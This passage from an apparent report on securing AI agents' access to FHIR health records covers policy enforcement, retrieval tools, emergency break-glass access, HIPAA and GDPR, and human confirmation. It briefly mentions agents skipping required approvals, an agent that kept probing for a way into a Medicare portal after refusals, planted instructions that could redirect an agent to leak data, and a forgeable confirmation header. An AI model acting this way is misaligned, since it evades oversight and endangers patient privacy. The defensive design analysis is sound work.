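Neither Progent's nor SEAgent's tests used a working FHIR server or real patient records. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) comes somewhat closer by testing rules on a team of agents that look for evidence of drug side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval and a user with the right role before it could search the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels. The agents typically skipped the approval when the rules weren't enforced, and enforcing them left accuracy unchanged over 15 trials. But drug labels are public, so the test didn't involve patient privacy.

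*Privacy Conductor* (2026) tested a fixed gate on synthetic documents, including 20 disclosures that rules derived from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, prohibit. The gate followed its policy correctly, but a language model supplied the labels that the policy used, and even the most accurate setup permitted 11 of the 20. Labeling the same documents again changed between 13 and 124 of 2,520 decisions. Twenty cases are few, but the result is a reason not to let a model decide what counts as sensitive. A FHIR server can often avoid relying on a model's labels because an Observation's type and its pointer to a patient are already in the data, though this is harder with free-text notes.

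### What narrower tools do to accuracy

Narrow tools are safer only if the agent can still find what it needs. Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, tested this with 2,931 questions about individual patients, based on real, de-identified hospital records. Some agents could write any FHIR query. Others had a retriever, which accepts a patient and a resource type and returns everything of that type, or accepts the identifier of a single resource. When each agent had one attempt and couldn't run code, open queries gave more correct answers with all four models:

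| Model | Open queries | Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 30% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27% | 17% |

The detailed results for o4-mini make this advantage look less attractive. On questions where the right answer was that the record contained nothing relevant, open queries scored 41% and the retriever 23%. These questions make up about 24% of the total, so they contribute roughly four percentage points, more than the entire overall gap. On questions about observations and medications, the retriever was slightly ahead, though both scored 5% or less.

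A likely explanation is that open queries often find nothing, which is the correct result when the record has no relevant data. In one case the agent searched for a patient's respiratory rate by its standard code, but the hospital had used a local code. The agent reported that no measurement existed, although the record contained one from 2 a.m. Overall, open queries found 43% of the resources needed to answer the questions, and the retriever found 58%. For a medication summary, the retriever's errors are more acceptable, because a false "nothing found" could hide an allergy.

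o4-mini did best, at 50%, with the retriever, several attempts and the ability to run code. Lee and colleagues didn't test open queries under those conditions, so the difference between 50% and 25% doesn't measure the benefit of a narrower tool.

A later study shows that training can make an agent with a narrow tool much more accurate. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, gave their agent a retriever that always requires a patient and a resource type, plus a tool for running code. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding correct answers raised its score on 424 of the benchmark's questions from 20% to 77%. Larger models with the same tools but without this training scored lower, with o4-mini at 47%, Gemini 3 Flash at 52% and GLM-5 at 59%. The trained model had learned the conventions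 of one server with 100 patients, so it might do less well at another hospital. Stronger models released since then may need less training.

The retriever can't search the whole hospital at once, but it fetches all of a patient's observations to find one potassium result. Patients in the benchmark have about 9,000 resources each, and in the best setup only about a third of what the agent retrieved was relevant. This exposes more of the record than the task requires and can overwhelm the model. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) found a similar trade-off with another query language. Fetching the data first sometimes exceeded the model's input limit, while writing a query first sometimes produced invalid syntax.

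The retriever also accepts any patient's identifier, so the data layer still has to refuse requests for patient 456's data. A better tool for the summary agent would take the patient's identifier from the SMART token and let the agent choose only the type of data, the test and the dates. Lee and colleagues recommend developing retrieval tools with finer filters, but neither they nor Knorr and colleagues tested such a tool against open queries.

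## Wrongful refusals and harmful requests that the rules allow

Even carefully written rules can block requests that a patient's care depends on, or allow requests that do harm. The delay caused by a wrongful refusal may hardly matter before a clinic visit next week, but it can be dangerous in an emergency.

Suppose patient 123 collapses and an ambulance brings him to a hospital that uses the `CareTeam` validator. The doctor on duty isn't on any of his care teams, so the server refuses all her requests for his records, as its administrators configured it to.

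### Guaranteed access for authors and patients

Some systems also let patients decide which professionals may see which records. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, Muslim and Grégoire (2026) argue that most such systems deny by default without guaranteeing basic access to the people who need it most. In one earlier design, a doctor could lose access to a note she had written because the patient had no consent on file for her. None of the five earlier designs they compared had an emergency override.

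Their framework adds two permissions that no consent can remove:

```
the author of record r     may always access r
the patient r is about     may always access r
```

If neither guarantee applies and the patient hasn't permitted access, the framework still refuses. Muslim and Grégoire therefore keep deny by default and add two permanent rules to it.

The framework guarantees authors access to their records, but it treats the professional who supervised a visit or hospital stay as the author of every record from it. A nurse who typed a note therefore has no guarantee, and neither does the doctor on duty when patient 123 collapses. The guarantee also never expires, so a specialist who saw a patient once keeps access to the records from that visit even if the patient objects.

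A hospital that adopts this idea should not extend the guarantee to agents. An agent that writes a page about every patient would gradually gain permanent access to thousands of records.

### Checking consents before they take effect

XACML resolves contradictions between policies only when a request arrives. A patient can therefore file a consent that has no effect and never find out. Muslim and Grégoire's framework checks each new consent first and rejects it in two cases:

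- It denies an author access to their own record.
- It contradicts an active consent for the same professional and the same record or episode.

The framework also removes duplicates, but its formulas, as published, miss an important kind of contradiction. Suppose patient 123 lets a cardiologist see everything from a hospital stay, then denies her access to one psychiatric note from that stay. One consent covers the stay and the other covers the note, so the check finds no conflict and activates both. When the cardiologist requests the note, the decision formula looks only for a consent that permits access, finds the one for the whole stay, and grants the request. The patient's denial has no effect, which is the problem the check was meant to prevent. The software may handle this case better than the formulas, but a hospital should test it.

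Muslim and Grégoire suggest that language models could help patients write consents, and that the same check could catch mistakes. The check could catch a contradiction, but not a mistake that creates no contradiction, such as a model naming the wrong cardiologist.

In tests of the framework on synthetic data, checking a new consent took an average of 1.62 milliseconds with 25,000 consents and 7.69 with 100,000. Access decisions were then faster because the server had fewer policies to search. With 10,000 policies, a decision took 4.2 to 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 to 7.8 for standard XACML. A hospital would hardly notice this difference, so the better reason to check consents early is that the patient is still there to correct them.

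### Emergency access based on vital signs

An emergency override is often called "break-glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm. In Muslim and Grégoire's version, the doctor has to supply evidence of an emergency, and the evidence determines what she sees:

1. The doctor logs in, and a biometric scan identifies the patient.
2. Medical devices send readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
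3. Fixed rules turn the readings into one or more emergency states, such as hypoxia.
4. A table lists which categories of past episode are relevant to each state.
5. A separate authority issues a signed token for this doctor, this patient and those categories, with a time limit.
6. The server releases the matching episodes and logs the use of the token.

The patient's consents play no part, so an old denial can't block access in an emergency.

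In simulations with 500 record elements, the system released 22% of them for trauma and 7% for hypoglycemia. With 1,000 elements, the shares fell to 14.5% and 4.5%. The simulations did not test whether a doctor would have needed the withheld elements, although Muslim and Grégoire write that the system preserves clinically essential information.

A fixed table can easily leave out something important. If patient 123 arrives after a car crash, the doctor needs to know that he takes warfarin, which makes bleeding worse. His warfarin order belongs to a cardiology episode, and the server releases it only if somebody linked cardiology to trauma. Some emergencies also don't show up in the readings. A person who has taken a dangerous overdose of acetaminophen may have normal vital signs for hours, but treatment works best if it starts early.

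### HL7's two roles for break-glass

HL7's draft guide to access policies relies on a doctor's judgment instead of device readings. It still lists break-glass as an open issue, but it outlines a scheme with two roles. Everyone who may declare an emergency has a standing role. The second role is temporary, and normally nobody has it. When a doctor with the standing role confirms that there is a safety concern, the system gives her the temporary role until she ends the emergency or a time limit expires.

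The guide's sample policy instead lets doctors open records labeled "restricted" only if the purpose of the request is `ETREAT`, the code for emergency treatment. The rule applies to the ordinary doctor role, not the temporary one. If a server accepted whatever purpose the client stated, an agent with a doctor's login could open restricted records by changing one code. The server should therefore set the purpose itself, after a doctor has declared the emergency.

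Break-glass also works only if the doctor knows there is something to find. If the server silently hides patient 123's HIV treatment, the doctor has no reason to declare an emergency. A hospital that hides restricted records could show emergency doctors the same reminder on every chart that it may be incomplete, so that the reminder doesn't reveal which patients have hidden records.

### Should an agent be able to break the glass?

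One reason to allow it is that an agent monitoring a ward at night could notice a patient deteriorating and collect the relevant history before a doctor reaches the bed.

The case against an override is stronger. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had kept looking for a way in after other requests failed, and an override would give such an agent one more thing to try. Someone could also plant a false claim of an emergency in a message that the agent reads. Break-glass also relies partly on deterrence, because a doctor who misuses it has to explain herself afterward and may lose her job, whereas an agent has no job to lose.

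In *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, Oke (2026) would limit emergency access to an approved path with a stated justification, an identifiable user, a time limit and a later review. Oke adds that a service that predicts readmissions should not use that path just to keep its optional scores available. The medication-summary agent should not use it just to keep summaries available either, because a clinician can wait for a summary or read the chart herself. Muslim and Grégoire's framework accepts emergency requests only from healthcare professionals.

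Without this power, the ward agent could still alert a doctor and prepare the request, and she could declare the emergency with one tap. The hospital also has to decide whether her declaration covers agents that use her login. Otherwise, an unrelated agent drafting her letters might gain access to restricted records for as long as the emergency lasts.

### When a refusal may break the law

US rules against "information blocking" limit how far health care providers and software makers may obstruct access to electronic health information. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the federal office for health IT (ONC), proposed to state that "access" and "use" include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems. Under that wording, a hospital would have had a harder time arguing that the rules don't protect a patient's own AI assistant.

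The office has not adopted this proposal. Its final rule of October 2026 delayed decisions on information blocking, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The proposal would not give every agent a right to read every record, but a hospital that refuses outside agents as a matter of policy should watch for the decision.

### Permitted requests that do harm

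A request can also match a rule, pass its validator and still do harm. Four kinds of harm call for different remedies:

| Harm | Could an authorization rule stop it? | Could a query limit? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small reads that add up | Partly, by limiting the agent to few patients | Yes, with a cap on patients | Reviewing the log |
| Use for another purpose | Only if the stated purpose is honest | No | Audits and contracts |
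| Disclosure after a lawful read | No | No, but it leaves less to disclose | Controlling where the agent can send data |
| A wrong but authorized write | Partly, by allowing only drafts | No | Dose checks and human confirmation |

#### Small reads that add up

A server normally judges each request separately. Suppose an agent may open any of the hospital's 50,000 charts because its rules use `LegitimateInterest`. A request to read one patient's medications is ordinary. At one patient a minute, slow enough to escape most rate limits, the agent would have everyone's medications in about five weeks.

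To prevent this, the server has to remember what the agent has already read. Let S be the set of patients whose records the agent has opened today, p the patient in the new request and k the daily limit:

```
permit only if the number of patients in S ∪ {p} is at most k
```

With a limit of 30 charts a day, copying the whole hospital's data would take more than four and a half years. But some staff, such as a pharmacist who checks every new order, have good reason to open hundreds of charts a day, so the limit has to vary by role. Like a rate limit, it also has to count all copies of an agent together. Confining the agent to one care team is simpler where the task allows it.

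An agent can also combine permitted reads within one chart to infer information it isn't allowed to read. The medication-summary agent has no permission to read Condition resources, where FHIR stores diagnoses. But if patient 123 takes antiretroviral drugs and has regular viral load tests, the agent can infer that he has HIV. A limit on patients doesn't prevent this. The hospital would have to hide the drugs and tests as well, which would make the summary dangerous. It may be better to accept that an agent that reads medications will infer diagnoses, and to protect the summary as if it contained them.

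#### Use for another purpose

HL7's sample policy lets doctors read clinical data only for treatment, but a server usually can't verify why someone wants a record, so the rule depends heavily on the requester's honesty. In a recent US case that involved no AI agent, GuardDog Telehealth obtained records "by asserting a treatment purpose" through Carequality, a framework that hospitals use to share records for patient care. GuardDog then gave the records to law firms, which it admitted in a proposed judgment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026). The judgment would bar GuardDog from two national exchange frameworks and make it delete the records within a week.

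The wider lawsuit, by Epic and several health care providers, alleges that a number of companies improperly obtained nearly 300,000 records. Health Gorilla, the network accused of giving them access, replies that the suit relies on facts it volunteered while cooperating with investigations. It can be hard even to establish who took the data. Epic accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving over 100,000 records but dropped its claims in June, according to *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026). SelfRx says it doesn't know who took them.

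A hospital's software can set the purpose of its own agent's requests when a clinician starts a task and prevent the agent from changing it, so the hospital does not have to trust a purpose that the agent states. When outsiders request records for treatment, the hospital can check afterward whether the treatment took place. A company that requests thousands of charts for treatment but never sends back a note or a test result deserves closer review.

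Oke proposes a more thorough approach based on "zero trust", the principle that a system should check each request instead of trusting users because they are inside the network. Oke applies this to everything that happens to the data after the first read. In the paper's example, a model scores patients on how likely they are to return to the hospital. Separate policy decisions cover reading the data, preparing it for the model, calculating the score and showing it to a nurse. The system records each decision with a link to the ones before it. If a required link is missing, the nurse is told that the score is unavailable instead of being shown a default or old one, and the team carries on with its usual assessment.

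For the medication summary, this would mean one check when the agent reads the orders, another when the software sends them to the model, and a third when the page goes to the clinician. If the agent followed a planted instruction to send the page elsewhere, the last check should block the transfer, provided the agent has no other way to send data.

Oke presents the design as a theory and reports no evaluation. A companion prototype covers only part of the data exchange and uses synthetic data. The readmission example uses no generative model, so it does not cover planted instructions. Oke acknowledges that someone can still misuse a valid session.

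#### Disclosure after a lawful read

The FHIR server can't control what happens to data once it has sent it. In Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data*, Eugene Vestel writes that FHIR covers access to data but not its use, such as whether the agent may keep a copy or send the data to a model provider in another country, and whether the provider may train a model on it. Vestel considers training the hardest to undo, because a company can delete a copy of a record but can't simply remove its influence from a trained model.

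Different laws may also apply when the data moves. Vestel writes that HIPAA usually stops applying when a patient gives records to a consumer chatbot, and the patient then has to rely on the Federal Trade Commission and state laws. In 2023 the commission took action against GoodRx and BetterHelp, which had shared users' health data with advertising platforms after telling users they would not.

The surest protection is to make it impossible for the agent to send the data anywhere. The Brussels hospital in Yuksel's study runs its model on its own server for this reason. A hospital that uses an outside provider relies on a contract covering data storage and model training, and on limits in the tool layer.

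Redaction reduces the damage. HealthClaw, an open-source layer between an agent and a FHIR server, shortens names, masks record numbers and removes the day and month from birth dates before the agent sees them. For a medication summary, the hospital's software could put the patient's full name back after the model has written the page. But someone with a rare disease may still be identifiable without a name.

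#### A wrong but authorized write

Suppose an agent is allowed to create medication orders for patient 123 and orders 10 mg of methotrexate a day instead of 10 mg a week. Confusing daily and weekly doses of methotrexate has killed patients. The order is well formed, for the right patient and within the agent's permissions, so authorization can't catch the error, but a dose check in the prescribing software might.

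The hospital can also require that any medication order the agent writes have the FHIR status "draft", which would leave the decision to a clinician. This works only if the server can check the status in the request and no other software acts on drafts.

### Technical permission and legal authorization

Oke distinguishes technical authorization, a system's decision to allow an action, from legal authorization, a recognized basis for the action. Under HIPAA, an authorization is a patient's formal permission for certain uses of health data that the law doesn't otherwise allow. Treatment normally doesn't need one.

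Access rules can allow a harmful request or refuse a lawful one. GuardDog's requests were technically permitted, but their stated purpose was false. The doctor treating patient 123 in the emergency department has a lawful reason to read his chart, but the server refuses her. A FHIR Consent resource isn't enough to determine whether a request is lawful, because it records what a patient agreed to and not everything the law allows. Oke advises recording the actual basis for each use and, when the law didn't require consent, stating that consent was not the basis.

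#### When "minimum necessary" applies

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard sounds like a legal version of least privilege, but its scope is narrower. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, organizations must take reasonable steps to limit their use, disclosure and requests to what a purpose requires. There are six exceptions:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or requests by one
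- disclosures to the patient
- uses or disclosures that the patient has authorized
- uses or disclosures required to comply with HIPAA's administrative rules
- disclosures to the US health department for enforcement
- uses or disclosures that other laws require

The exception for treatment covers exchanges between providers but not use within one organization, as HHS's *FAQ 208* explains. The standard therefore applies differently to similar tasks:

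| What the agent does | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|
| Summarizes patient 123's chart for a doctor at the same hospital | Yes |
| Requests his records from another hospital in order to treat him | No |
| Gives him a copy of his own records | No |
| Sends his records to an insurer for payment | Yes |
| Uses his records in a study that he has authorized | No |

Even where the standard applies, hospitals have a lot of discretion. They may let doctors and nurses see entire records for treatment if their policies explicitly allow it and explain why. They don't have to review each use. The law therefore doesn't require rules as narrow as the medication-summary agent's eight. The main reason for such narrow rules is that an agent that can read less can also disclose less if someone misleads it.

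The guidance dates from 2002 and 2003 and doesn't mention AI. It tells hospitals to identify the "persons or classes of persons" who need access, and an agent is neither. The cautious reading is that an agent needs its own entry in the policy, with a list of the data its task requires. A hospital that gives an agent a doctor's access to whole records should be able to explain why the agent needs that much access.

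#### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is closer to deny by default, because it prohibits processing health data unless one of a list of exceptions applies, such as providing care or protecting the life of someone who can't consent. Its requirement to limit data to what is necessary has no general exemption for treatment, so a European hospital has a stronger legal reason to restrict its agent. It also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, although its rules for research are more lenient.

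The European Health Data Space regulation gives patients the right to restrict which professionals see their records, with an override to protect vital interests. That right will apply from 2029 at the earliest.

### Asking a person

A server doesn't have to choose between permitting and refusing. It can also hold a request until a person confirms it. HealthClaw does this for clinical writes. Suppose an agent wants to record a blood pressure:

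1. The agent proposes the write, and HealthClaw checks it and returns a preview without saving anything.
2. The agent tries to commit the write. Without a separate short-lived token, it gets the error "401 Unauthorized".
3. With the token, it gets "428 Precondition Required" until a person confirms.
4. After the confirmation, HealthClaw saves the blood pressure and logs who proposed and who approved it.

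The weak point is how HealthClaw checks that a person has confirmed an action. For clinical writes, it checks for a particular header, which any program that writes its own requests can add. Vestel acknowledges this and calls the header a compensating control, not proof that a person acted. HealthClaw has already replaced the header for actions such as phone calls and text messages, which need a single-use credential from a separate approval path. Sending a text message therefore has a stronger check than changing a patient's record. The project's sample self-test still gives a grade of A and a pass for human involvement, so a hospital can learn little from such a grade.

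A better confirmation would come through a channel that the agent can't use, such as the clinician's own phone. It should also show data from the server, not just the agent's description of it. If the agent missed a penicillin allergy and proposes amoxicillin, a clinician who sees only the agent's reasoning will probably miss the allergy too.

When the agent in CareAgents, a patient app built on HealthClaw, fills in a form for a new doctor, the patient has to confirm each medication and each allergy separately. The app never infers "no known allergies" from an empty list, and instead asks the patient to state it. A hospital could apply the same rule to its medication-summary agent, with a clinician confirming any claim that a patient has no allergies.

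Requiring a person to confirm an agent's actions can also cause wrongful refusals. If an agent proposes to stop a dangerous drug at 2 a.m. and nobody sees the prompt until 8 a.m., the patient may get another dose. Urgent proposals need to reach someone on duty, and an unanswered prompt should never count as approval.

#### Do reviewers stay attentive?

Human confirmation protects patients only if reviewers notice mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 orders and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets two through, while one who catches 30% lets 14 through. The log looks much the same in both cases because each reviewer approved nearly every order.

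Clinicians probably won't read every prompt. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But people who learn that most prompts don't matter may also dismiss important ones.

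Attentive reviewers can also be misled. Oke cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice impaired people's decisions. The experiment is weaker evidence about confirmation prompts because it tested how people respond to bad advice, not whether their attention fades over hundreds of approvals. Oke also warns that detailed, polished background information might make people trust a wrong answer more, though nobody has tested this for the proposed design.

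A hospital can test how often its clinicians catch errors by mixing known ones into the proposed orders in a training copy of the record system. It can also reserve confirmation prompts for writes that are hard to reverse or could injure someone, because a clinician who confirms five orders a day is more likely to read them than one who confirms 200.
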